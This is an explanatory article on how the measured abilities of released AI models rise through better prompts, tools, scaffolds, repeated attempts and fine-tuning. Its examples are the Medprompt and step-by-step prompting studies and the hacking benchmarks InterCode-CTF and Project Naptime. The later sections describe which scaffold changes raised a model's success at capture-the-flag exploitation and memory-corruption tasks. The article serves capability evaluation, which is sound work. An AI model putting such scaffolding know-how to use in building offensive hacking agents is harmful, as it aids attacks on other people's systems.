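# Measuring what older, already released AI models can do

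## What it means to test an older model again

An AI model's measured abilities can rise after its release, even if nobody trains a new model. People find better prompts, write better software around the model, allow it more attempts or computing time, or train it a little further, and it then scores higher on the next test. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 85 hacking exercises of high-school level. The model solved 26 with a basic set-up and, four months after its release, 79 with a better one.

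Both tests used the same dated version of the model, so its parameters, or weights, the large set of numbers fixed by training, were the same. The set-ups differed in the prompt, the tools, the number of steps, the number of attempts at each exercise (one in the basic test, five in the other), and the scaffold, which is the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and the results back to the model in a loop. A score depends on both the model and the set-up, so "GPT-4o solves 26 of these 85 exercises" is incomplete without a description of the set-up.

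Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the score it would reach with better elicitation. For GPT-4o, the gap in the first test was at least 53 exercises. It may be larger, because nobody has shown that 79 is the highest score the model can reach.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and an older model is one that newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o was first a frontier model and later an older one. Developers use the narrower term "legacy", which in OpenAI's *Deprecations* means a model that no longer receives updates. An older model can still have its developer's full support.

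### Who can still work on an older model

How far anyone can close the gap depends on access. While a developer serves a model from its own computers, outsiders reach it through an API, which lets programs send text and receive answers. They can rewrite the prompts, attach tools, build scaffolds and pay for more attempts. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of data, only as far as the developer permits. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran into this limit with GPT-4, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered only training on example answers and probably adjusted just a small part of the model. METR thought that full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

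OpenAI had no such limit, and METR measured the effect of OpenAI's further training on GPT-4. On 195 tasks in programming, system administration and question answering, the GPT-4 that came out of the main training run succeeded 5% of the time with a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time with much the same scaffold. METR's own prompts, tools and a trained ranking of possible actions then added 8 percentage points, a gain too small to rule out chance. This suggests that the company serving a model is best placed to raise its score, and that company can also change or withdraw the model.

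Developers withdraw models fairly soon after release. OpenAI distinguishes between active models, deprecated models (still usable, but with a retirement announced) and models it has shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the last stage "retired", and its *Model deprecations* warns that requests to a retired model will fail. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) gave February 13, 2026 as the day GPT-4o would leave the ChatGPT app, with no change to the API at that time. The title of a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, but the model has several dated versions, which may not all be shut down at the same time.

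None of this applies once a developer has published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model for as long as they like and retrain every part of it, and nobody can recall the copies. Skill and money still matter, though. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that malicious actors differ widely in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford.

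Outsiders cannot test a retired model again if its weights were never published, so they have to rely on the last published scores, even if the tests were poorly set up. The developer may still be able to test it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could make old models available again.

### Five kinds of enhancement

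Davidson, Denain and two colleagues survey what people can do to a finished model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). They call all such techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds.

With tools, a model that is bad at long division can pass the problem to a calculator and copy the result into its answer. Prompting changes only the text given to the model, for example by putting a few solved problems before the new one or asking it to reason step by step before it answers. Scaffolding puts a program around the model. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold in April 2023, had GPT-4 list sub-tasks, order them, store them and carry them out, so that it kept to a goal over many steps.

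Another kind selects one answer from many instead of improving each answer. For example, if a model answers the same problem seventy times and writes "5" fifty times and "4" twenty times, the user submits "5". The remaining kind improves the data for fine-tuning. Ordinary text-cleaning software tends to strip symbols from scientific papers. To build Minerva, a model for mathematics, researchers wrote software that kept the formulas intact, then fine-tuned Google's PaLM model on the result.

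The kinds overlap, and most agents (models that a scaffold lets act on their own) combine several. AISI's list of elicitation techniques is close to the first four kinds, but it also includes having several copies of a model criticise one another. It leaves out further training. Whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or adds a new one is disputed, and the question matters most for open-weight models.

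### The compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge test, so raw scores make it hard to compare the benefit of a calculator with that of a better prompt. Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into a common unit, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They rely on the well-documented finding that models with more training compute tend to do better across a wide range of tests. The conversion has four steps.

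1. Take a model whose training used compute *C*, and measure its score *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p′* of a model with the same training compute *C* and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need in order to reach *p′*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

A gain of 5 on a test means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes that training is always efficient, so that *C* is the least compute that could have produced *p*.

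Step 3 is difficult because nobody is going to train a large new model just to find *C′*. One alternative is to plot the scores of several unenhanced models against their compute, fit a curve, and read *C′* off it. The other is to find a smaller, enhanced model that beats a larger, unenhanced one. *C′* must then be greater than the larger model's compute, so the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's is a minimum for the gain. Most of the paper's figures are minimums of this sort.

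Toolformer is one of them. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and taught it to call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J itself proposed places in ordinary web text where a call might be useful. Software made the calls, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the following words easier for GPT-J to predict. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it. For comparison they ran GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, which has 175 billion parameters. A selection of their scores:

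| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MAWPS) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Date calculations (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

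Fine-tuning GPT-J to use tools, which produced Toolformer, gave a gain equivalent to multiplying its training compute by anything from about 1 to more than 20, depending on the test. The fine-tuning itself took about a thousandth of the compute of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-J's training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations and GPT-3's about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer beats GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain there is more than 20. On the question-answering tests, GPT-3 stays ahead, and the best available comparison is OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with about 7 times GPT-J's compute. Toolformer beats OPT, so the gain is more than 7. On questions in foreign languages, the translator brought no significant improvement, so the gain is about 1.

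The estimate of 20 is also somewhat doubtful. GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different model families, with different training data, and Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two cases where this makes their estimate less reliable. The comparison also used the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and gave it no solved examples in the prompt. In the same survey, solved examples alone produce a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. GPT-3 would presumably have been harder to beat with better prompting or a calculator.

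The column with the tools switched off gives a cleaner comparison, since the parameters are identical. Switching the tools on raises the ASDiv score from 14.8 to 40.4, and the calculator accounts for almost all of the difference on the arithmetic tests. In the test of facts, the question-answering tool was itself another language model, and Toolformer consulted it in 98% of cases. The combined score of model and tools is therefore the right one for assessing what a user could do with GPT-J, but it is a poor measure of what GPT-J knows.

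### What the survey found, and how far to trust it

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Running costs varied much more, from no increase to a hundred or more times as much per answer. GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million, by the survey's figure. One percent of that is $500,000, and many more organisations can afford that than can afford to train such a model.

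Davidson and colleagues made these estimates in 2023 without running any experiments. They took the numbers from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests on which their own techniques did well. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain at one model size may not hold at another, and that gains probably do not multiply when someone combines techniques.

Their two attempts to measure the gain from step-by-step reasoning show how much the choice of data matters. The first used Google's PaLM models and gave a gain of about 9 or more on several tests. But the largest PaLM model had seen too little training data for its size, so it scored lower than it should have for its compute, which made the prompt look more effective than it was. The second attempt used models that had probably had better-balanced training. It gave gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, and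 a meaningless figure on the eighth because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

A technique's estimated gain can be huge simply because extra training barely moves the test score, so anything that does move it looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training. For Minerva with majority voting, a fitted line on one mathematics test put the gain as equivalent to 1.2 million times as much training, and the paper reporting this estimate calls some of these numbers implausible. For agents the ratio often has no meaning, because a bare language model cannot browse or run code, however large it is.

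The measure is still used despite all this. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied it to reasoning training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Reasoning training is additional training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The central estimate was a gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The pairings are partly guesses, and the newer models also write far more text per answer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing more.

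Whether a model counts as new or as an improved older model is partly a decision about labels. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than the models they were built from, yet o1 was sold under a new name. GPT-4 kept its name after the further training that METR measured.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to treat any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound on what is possible. Solving a task under one set-up shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt or one more tool.

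A model's ability on a test is the highest score it can reach under any set-up within a given budget and level of access. An actual test tries only one or a few set-ups, so its score can equal that maximum but not exceed it. Nobody can compute the maximum, because it covers techniques that haven't been invented yet. This is why some developers leave a safety margin between a measured score and the level they consider dangerous.

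The bound holds only if the model's successes reflect its ability. A score can be too high because the model saw the answers during training, as Turtayev and colleagues suspected for some of their exercises, because it guessed correctly, or because the scoring was wrong. On a small set of tasks, sampling error can also make the score too high or too low. METR's 30% had a margin of 6 percentage points either way.

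A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Further attempts at elicitation can distinguish the two. When Schick and colleagues gave some of the same tools to smaller and older models from the GPT-2 family, those below about 775 million parameters scored much the same with and without the tools, apart from some benefit from the Wikipedia search, so their low scores seem to reflect weak ability. The raw GPT-4's 5% is harder to interpret, because METR had spent only a day or two on its prompt and thought better results likely. METR also tried two publicly available scaffolds with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple one, which suggests that a tester can easily lower a score without meaning to.

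METR took the small gain from its own scaffolds as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. Nine months later, Turtayev and colleagues tripled GPT-4o's score. The results concern different models and tasks, so they do not strictly conflict, and different starting points probably explain part of the difference. METR began with a budget of 500,000 tokens (word pieces) per task, at which its agents had stopped improving, while GPT-4o began with ten actions per exercise. The large gain in GPT-4o's score reflects that initial set-up at least as much as it reflects the model.

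## GPT-3 and GPT-4 with better prompts

Prompting is the easiest form of elicitation because it only requires sending text to a model. The most striking results date from 2022 and 2023, when adding a sentence or a few solved problems to the prompt let GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperform models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the same kind of test. Newer models seem to need such help less, but the evidence is limited.

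### Asking for the steps

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question. They mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. A fine-tuned GPT-3 had reached 33% on GSM8K in earlier work.

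The procedure calls the model twice. In the first call, the model reads the question and the added sentence and writes out its reasoning. The second call sends all of that back, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and software takes the first number in the model's reply as the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues had introduced it earlier in 2022, using solved examples that included the reasoning. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith, compared with 33.8% when the eight examples contained only questions and answers.

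A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. Suppose it is asked how many pens are left when four boxes hold 12 pens each and a teacher gives away 15. If it has to answer at once, it must do both the multiplication and the subtraction in the computation for the first token of the answer. If it first writes "4 × 12 = 48", it can read the 48 from its own text and only has to subtract. This also explains why two easier sets of problems, which don't need several steps, showed no clear gain.

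Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, so extra words help only if they get the model to reason. The best sentence scored somewhat higher because it was picked using the test problems themselves, but five others also scored above 70%.

Some of the other gains in the same paper came partly or wholly from a bad starting prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But guessing would score far above 12.7%, which suggests that the model often failed to answer yes or no. When the researchers changed the plain prompt's closing phrase to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning. The same change raised the plain MultiArith score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the bad prompt explains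 little of the arithmetic gain.

### Medprompt

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, for their paper *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. For a baseline, they kept the prompts as simple as possible and made the model answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 78.9% with no examples in the prompt and 81.4% with five random ones. On a smaller set of official sample questions, a basic prompt to reason step by step did not improve its score.

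Eight months later, an overlapping team (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on the same questions with a new method called Medprompt. Medprompt combines chosen examples, reasoning that GPT-4 writes for itself, and a vote among its answers. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical material, had scored 86.5%.

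To choose the examples, an embedding model turns every question in a separate training set into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. For each exam question, software finds the five training questions whose lists are closest to the exam question's list and adds them to the prompt with their answers.

Each example also contains reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4 work through the training questions and threw out any that it got wrong, assuming that its reasoning was unreliable too. Bad reasoning can still lead to the right answer, so the filter lets some of it through. In a side test with five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own reasoning and 83.8% with reasoning that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

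Medprompt uses a vote because GPT-4 tends to choose some positions in the list of options more often than others, whatever the options are. It asks each question five times, shuffles the options each time, and submits the most frequent answer. Using twenty examples and eleven votes raised the score a little further, to 90.6%.

Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and the examples and the voting added 2.2 each, though these figures depend on the order in which the parts were added. Written reasoning, which had not helped GPT-4 in March, therefore made the largest contribution in November. The prompts and questions differed between the two trials, but the change in results is still a good reason not to conclude much from one failed attempt at elicitation.

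In March, the team had also tested a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. With five examples, that version scored 86.1% on MedQA, almost five points higher than the released version. OpenAI's further training, which greatly raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks, seems to have made it slightly worse at exam questions, at least with these simple prompts.

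Some of Medprompt's nine-point gain may come from a newer version of GPT-4 rather than the prompts. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), the original Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, whereas the 81.4% score came from the March version of GPT-4.

The questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data. While designing Medprompt, the researchers held out a fifth of each dataset, and the method did slightly better on that part (91.3% on average, against 90.6% on the rest). That rules out a prompt fitted to the questions, but it can't show whether GPT-4 was trained on them. The team had also checked in March whether GPT-4 could reproduce the official exam questions nearly word for word. It couldn't, but a model can be trained on a text without being able to recite it.

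A later exam mostly avoids both problems. The 2024 paper used 275 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam held in February 2024, after GPT-4 Turbo was released. The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five examples in the prompt and 92.7% with Medprompt. Medprompt therefore removed about 43% of the errors on the Japanese exam, compared with 47% on MedQA. The Japanese set is small, and the two scores differ by only 15 questions, but the result suggests that most of the original gain was real.

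### What changed with o1-preview

The 2024 paper was mainly about o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. With a plain prompt and no examples, the model scored 96.0% on MedQA and 98.2% on the Japanese exam. Reasoning training had taught it to work step by step, which people had prompted GPT-3 to do by adding a sentence.

Parts of Medprompt no longer helped with o1-preview, and putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score. Voting still raised the score on every test, and so did telling the model to reason for longer. Nori and colleagues also cite an experiment in which meaningless intermediate text improved a model's answers, so some of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting may come from the extra computation.

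The measured gap between old and new models depends partly on the prompt. On the Japanese exam, GPT-4 Turbo trails o1-preview by about 11 points with simple prompts and by 5.5 with Medprompt, which is about half as much. On one set of clinical questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher than o1-preview, with 95.8% against 93.6%.

Higher scores cost more, though. At October 2024 prices, a run through MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and ordinary examples (88%), about $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and about $500 with o1-preview and a vote among five answers (96%). Voting and long prompts multiply the cost of every answer, even if a good prompt costs little to write.

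### Do newer models gain less?

One comparison of old and new models comes from an independent researcher, Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. He ran three prompts on GSM8K with gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and gpt-5. The plain prompt contained only the question. Another added the step-by-step sentence, and the last added strict rules as well, such as a ban on using common sense or outside knowledge. Each model got 100 problems, and only gpt-5 got the full set of 1,317. The scores, in percent:

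| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o | gpt-5 | gpt-5, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.0 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.4 |
| Step by step with rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.0 |

On the samples of 100, the step-by-step sentence raised accuracy by 5 percentage points for gpt-4o-mini, 5 for gpt-4o and 2 for gpt-5. But gpt-5 made only three errors without it. The sentence removed 36% of errors for gpt-4o-mini, 42% for gpt-4o and, on the full set, 39% for gpt-5. By that measure it helped gpt-5 about as much as the others, and gpt-5's smaller gain in percentage points is mostly a ceiling effect.

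The rules helped gpt-4o a good deal, but on the full set gpt-5 made exactly as many errors with them as with no instructions. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another. When told not to use common sense, gpt-5 took this to mean three times as old, but with the ordinary step-by-step prompt it read the phrase as most people would.

These numbers are weak evidence. Khan asked each question once and gives no margins of error, and gpt-5's plain score differs by three points between the sample and the full set. The paper identifies its gpt-5 as a preview version dated October 2024, well before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it's unclear which model he tested. One example that the paper presents as a failure of the ordinary step-by-step prompt ends in the correct answer. The paper's gpt-4o-mini is a smaller version of gpt-4o, not its predecessor.

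Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared three pairs of older and newer models on writing Python functions. They used 195 of 218 tasks, dropping those for which some answer contained no usable code. They ran each model three times with a plain prompt and with four alternatives: two examples, a step-by-step instruction, examples of both correct and incorrect reasoning, and an instruction to express the reasoning as code. The table gives the average number of tasks solved with the plain prompt, and how many more or fewer the model solved with each alternative.

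| Model | Plain | Two examples | Step by step | Correct and incorrect reasoning | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |

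Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently between older and newer models in each family. GPT-4o gained less from examples than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Two techniques that had helped Mistral-7B hurt Mistral-Large. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Most of the alternative techniques hurt the older model, while the newer one gained from examples and especially from the mixture of correct and incorrect reasoning. No model solved half of the tasks, so a ceiling effect can't explain these differences.

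However, an elicitation gap depends on the best prompt available, so the largest number in each row matters more than the average. That number did not clearly fall in any of the three pairs. It barely changed between GPT-3.5 Turbo (8.3 tasks) and GPT-4o (7.7), and it rose from 7.3 to 9.7 in the Mistral pair and from 0.3 to 4.7 in the Qwen pair.

Even GPT-4o's weaker response to examples may not be reliable. The study partly repeats an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues, in which two examples raised GPT-4o's score on the same 195 tasks from 47.7% to 51.6%. That is a gain of between seven and eight tasks, close to what GPT-3.5 Turbo gained in the repeat. In the repeat, GPT-4o rose only from 42.3% to 43.6%, and it isn't clear why its scores were lower. Mistral-Large and Mistral-7B differ in size (about 123 billion and 7 billion parameters) as well as age, so comparing them doesn't show which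 difference matters.

### Are the gaps largest in older models?

On GSM8K, the step-by-step sentence raised text-davinci-002's score by 30 points in 2022 and gpt-4o's by 5 points in 2025. These gains alone don't show that better prompts help older models more, because gpt-4o started at 88% and could have gained at most 12 points. The sentence removed about 34% of the older model's errors and 42% of the newer one's. These shares are probably similar partly by luck, because the plain prompts weren't equivalent. Kojima and colleagues' plain prompt pushed the model straight to an answer, while Khan's let gpt-4o write out its steps unasked.

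Neither measure is obviously right. Gains in points shrink near the top of the scale, whatever the prompt. The share of errors becomes unreliable there because some of the remaining errors come from faults in the test. Google researchers found that a small but notable portion of MedQA questions had wrong labels, missing information or ambiguities, and o1-preview may already have reached the highest score possible on the set.

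A model's age alone is also a poor predictor of how much a better prompt will help. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models with 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the small ones gained little from writing out steps. In the GPT-3 and PaLM families, the gain grew with model size. A plausible explanation is that a prompt helps most when a model can carry out the steps but doesn't unless asked, as with the largest GPT-3 in 2022. Smaller models couldn't do the steps well enough, and o1-preview did them without being asked.

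These studies also mostly try old techniques on new models. Chain-of-thought prompting was common knowledge by the time developers trained the newer models, and OpenAI built it into o1-preview's training. A small gain from it therefore shows that the models already learned this technique in training, but not how much a different prompt would help. People have had years to look for better prompts for older models. Newer models gain more from larger token budgets, and GPT-4o could still gain a lot from better prompts inside agents, where the prompt also affects how a model plans and uses its tools.

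## GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a hacking benchmark

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level security exercises. Four teams published scores on it between 2023 and the end of 2024, and the best result rose from 40 of 100 exercises to 81 of 85. Newer models and better scaffolds each account for part of the rise. The last team also ran one model with both a basic and a better scaffold, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

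In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the participant receives a program or some files with a deliberate weakness and has to find a secret string of text called the flag. In 2023, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built the benchmark described in *Language Agents as Hackers* from 100 exercises in picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Two of the researchers prepared all 100 in six hours, an average of 3.5 minutes each. They solved each exercise on the competition's website, copied its files into an isolated test environment, and solved it again there to make sure that an agent could do so.

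Yang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 ten turns per exercise. In each turn the model wrote a command, and software ran it and returned the output. GPT-4 found 40 of the 100 flags. It solved 20 of 33 exercises in general computer skills, but only 7 of 27 in reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does. Yang and colleagues reported that it never solved an exercise after the fourth turn, and concluded that it has trouble changing its approach when its first idea fails.

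In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks. That September, *EnIGMA*, a scaffold that lets a model operate interactive programs such as a debugger, solved 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev and colleagues, who quote both figures, reported solving 81 of 85. They work at Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

### What Palisade changed

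The initial agent was close to the 2023 design. It had ten turns and could see only its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut to its first 500 characters. The team read the logs of the agent's attempts and fixed what seemed to go wrong.

The team gave the agent its full history and raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters. Agents had often found a flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so the team allowed 12 turns. They used OpenAI's structured output feature, which holds replies to a fixed format, so that the software could reliably find the command in each reply. They also installed programs and packages that the model had tried to use. They left out interactive programs, though EnIGMA was designed around them.

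The next change was to have the agent list the available files, write a plan, and revise it partway through. Planning beat the basic agent, but a design called ReAct (reasoning and acting) did better. In ReAct, the model writes down a thought about the latest output before choosing each command, much as in chain-of-thought prompting. The first version of the ReAct agent solved 83% of the exercises.

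The final design, ReAct&Plan, combined the two. It had 30 turns, with one planning step before the twelfth turn, and the team gave it five attempts at each exercise, resetting everything between attempts. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands and o1-preview wrote the plan, so the headline score of 81 came from both models working together. The team also tried a search that explored several commands at each step and kept the most promising, but it did no better.

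Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts mattered. They changed one thing at a time in the final design and counted how many of the 85 exercises each version solved.

| Change to the final design | Solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and commands | 71 | −10 |
| InterCode's own command parsing, no structured output | 73 | −8 |
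| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | −4 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | −3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | −3 |
| No planning step | 78 | −3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | −2 |

Apart from the change of model, structured output made the largest difference. Without it, the software has to find the command in free text, and it can fail even when the model's approach is right. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had to drop GPT-3.5 and two open-weight models from their test because these models didn't reliably produce commands the software could read.

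The smaller differences are hard to rank because the table gives one number per variant with no margin of error, and the same agent could solve an exercise in one attempt and fail it in the next. Removing one part at a time can also understate that part's value, because other parts may compensate. For example, an agent with no plan still has 30 turns to recover from a bad start.

The ablation never removes the written thoughts or the full history, so it can't show what they contributed. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement based on a comparison of whole designs.

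### GPT-4o before and after

The last row of the table is the most useful for measuring an elicitation gap, because there GPT-4o did all the work itself. But its increase from 26 exercises solved to 79 also reflects a change from one attempt to five. With the basic scaffold and ten attempts, it solved 43.

Repeated attempts alone added 17 solved exercises. The better scaffold then added at least 36 more, even though it had half as many attempts. The number of exercises GPT-4o left unsolved fell from 42 to 6.

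With the basic scaffold, the older GPT-4 beat GPT-4o, solving 40 exercises in one attempt and 53 in ten. Those results alone would have suggested that OpenAI's newer model was worse at hacking. Perhaps GPT-4o handled the loose command format and short history less well, but the published tests don't establish this. All the later designs used GPT-4o or its smaller version for the commands, so they don't show how much GPT-4 would have improved.

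The scaffold could also outweigh a difference between models. GPT-4o-mini solved 71 exercises in the final design, while o1-preview solved 49 with the basic scaffold. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-4o-mini had five attempts to o1-preview's one and worked from plans that o1-preview had written. Still, ranking these models by their scores with the basic scaffold would have given a poor idea of what people could do with them.

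### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Success within *k* attempts, or @k, is the share of exercises that an agent solves at least once in *k* independent attempts. The test environment reports whether a flag is right, so the agent needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to settle on a single final answer, as Medprompt does by voting.

If an agent has a chance *p* of solving an exercise in one attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of solving the exercise at least once is therefore

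1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

GPT-4 solved 47% of the 85 exercises in one attempt. If it had a 47% chance of solving each exercise on every attempt, the chance of failing an exercise ten times would be 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.0017, and ten attempts would solve 99.8% of the exercises on average. GPT-4 actually solved 62% in ten attempts, leaving 32 unsolved.

The agent's chance of solving an exercise in one attempt must therefore vary a great deal between exercises. For a given average chance, extra attempts help less when the chances are unequal. For example, if the agent has a 50% chance on each of two exercises, ten attempts at each will almost certainly solve both. If it always solves one and never the other, the average is still 50%, but ten attempts at each solve only one.

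GPT-4's results fit a simple pattern in which it has about a 75% chance per attempt of solving each of 53 exercises and no chance of solving the other 32. For GPT-4o, the pattern would be about a 60% chance on each of 43 exercises and none on the other 42. The real chances surely vary more. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so the models probably had a small chance on some of the exercises they never solved, and would have solved them with more attempts.

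*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for any single problem a model can solve at all, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average success rate over many problems improves much more slowly, because it increasingly depends on problems the model is very unlikely to solve on any one attempt. Going from one attempt to ten can therefore raise the average a lot, while another ten may add little.

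With the better scaffold, GPT-4o failed only six exercises in total, so it must have solved at least 36 of the 42 that it failed ten times in the other set-up. Its near-zero chance of solving those exercises was specific to that set-up. More attempts help with bad luck, but they do little about a fault in the test, because the same obstacle is there every time. For example, the software might cut off the output just before the important line, or the right program might not be installed.

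### More attempts with a better scaffold

Project Naptime shows in more detail how attempts and scaffolds combine. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, retested models on two parts of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In the buffer overflow tests, a model has to exploit a program that can write past the end of a block of memory. In the advanced memory corruption tests, it has to find an input that crashes a program.

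With Meta's original prompt, the model received a whole source file and had to give a single answer without writing out its reasoning. Naptime gave it up to 16 steps, room to reason, tools for reading code and running programs, and an automatic check of the result. Glazunov and Brand ran GPT-4 Turbo with both set-ups and different numbers of attempts. The memory corruption scores below come from a corrected version of the tests, and both set-ups used the same improved crash detection.

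| Test and set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold produced most of the gain in a single attempt. On memory corruption, it added only 6 points with one attempt but 23 with twenty. Repeating Meta's prompt stopped helping by the tenth attempt, while Naptime's agent, which could test different ideas, still gained a little after that. Extra attempts therefore helped more with Naptime's scaffold, and a tester who changed only the scaffold or only the number of attempts would have seen much less of the gap.

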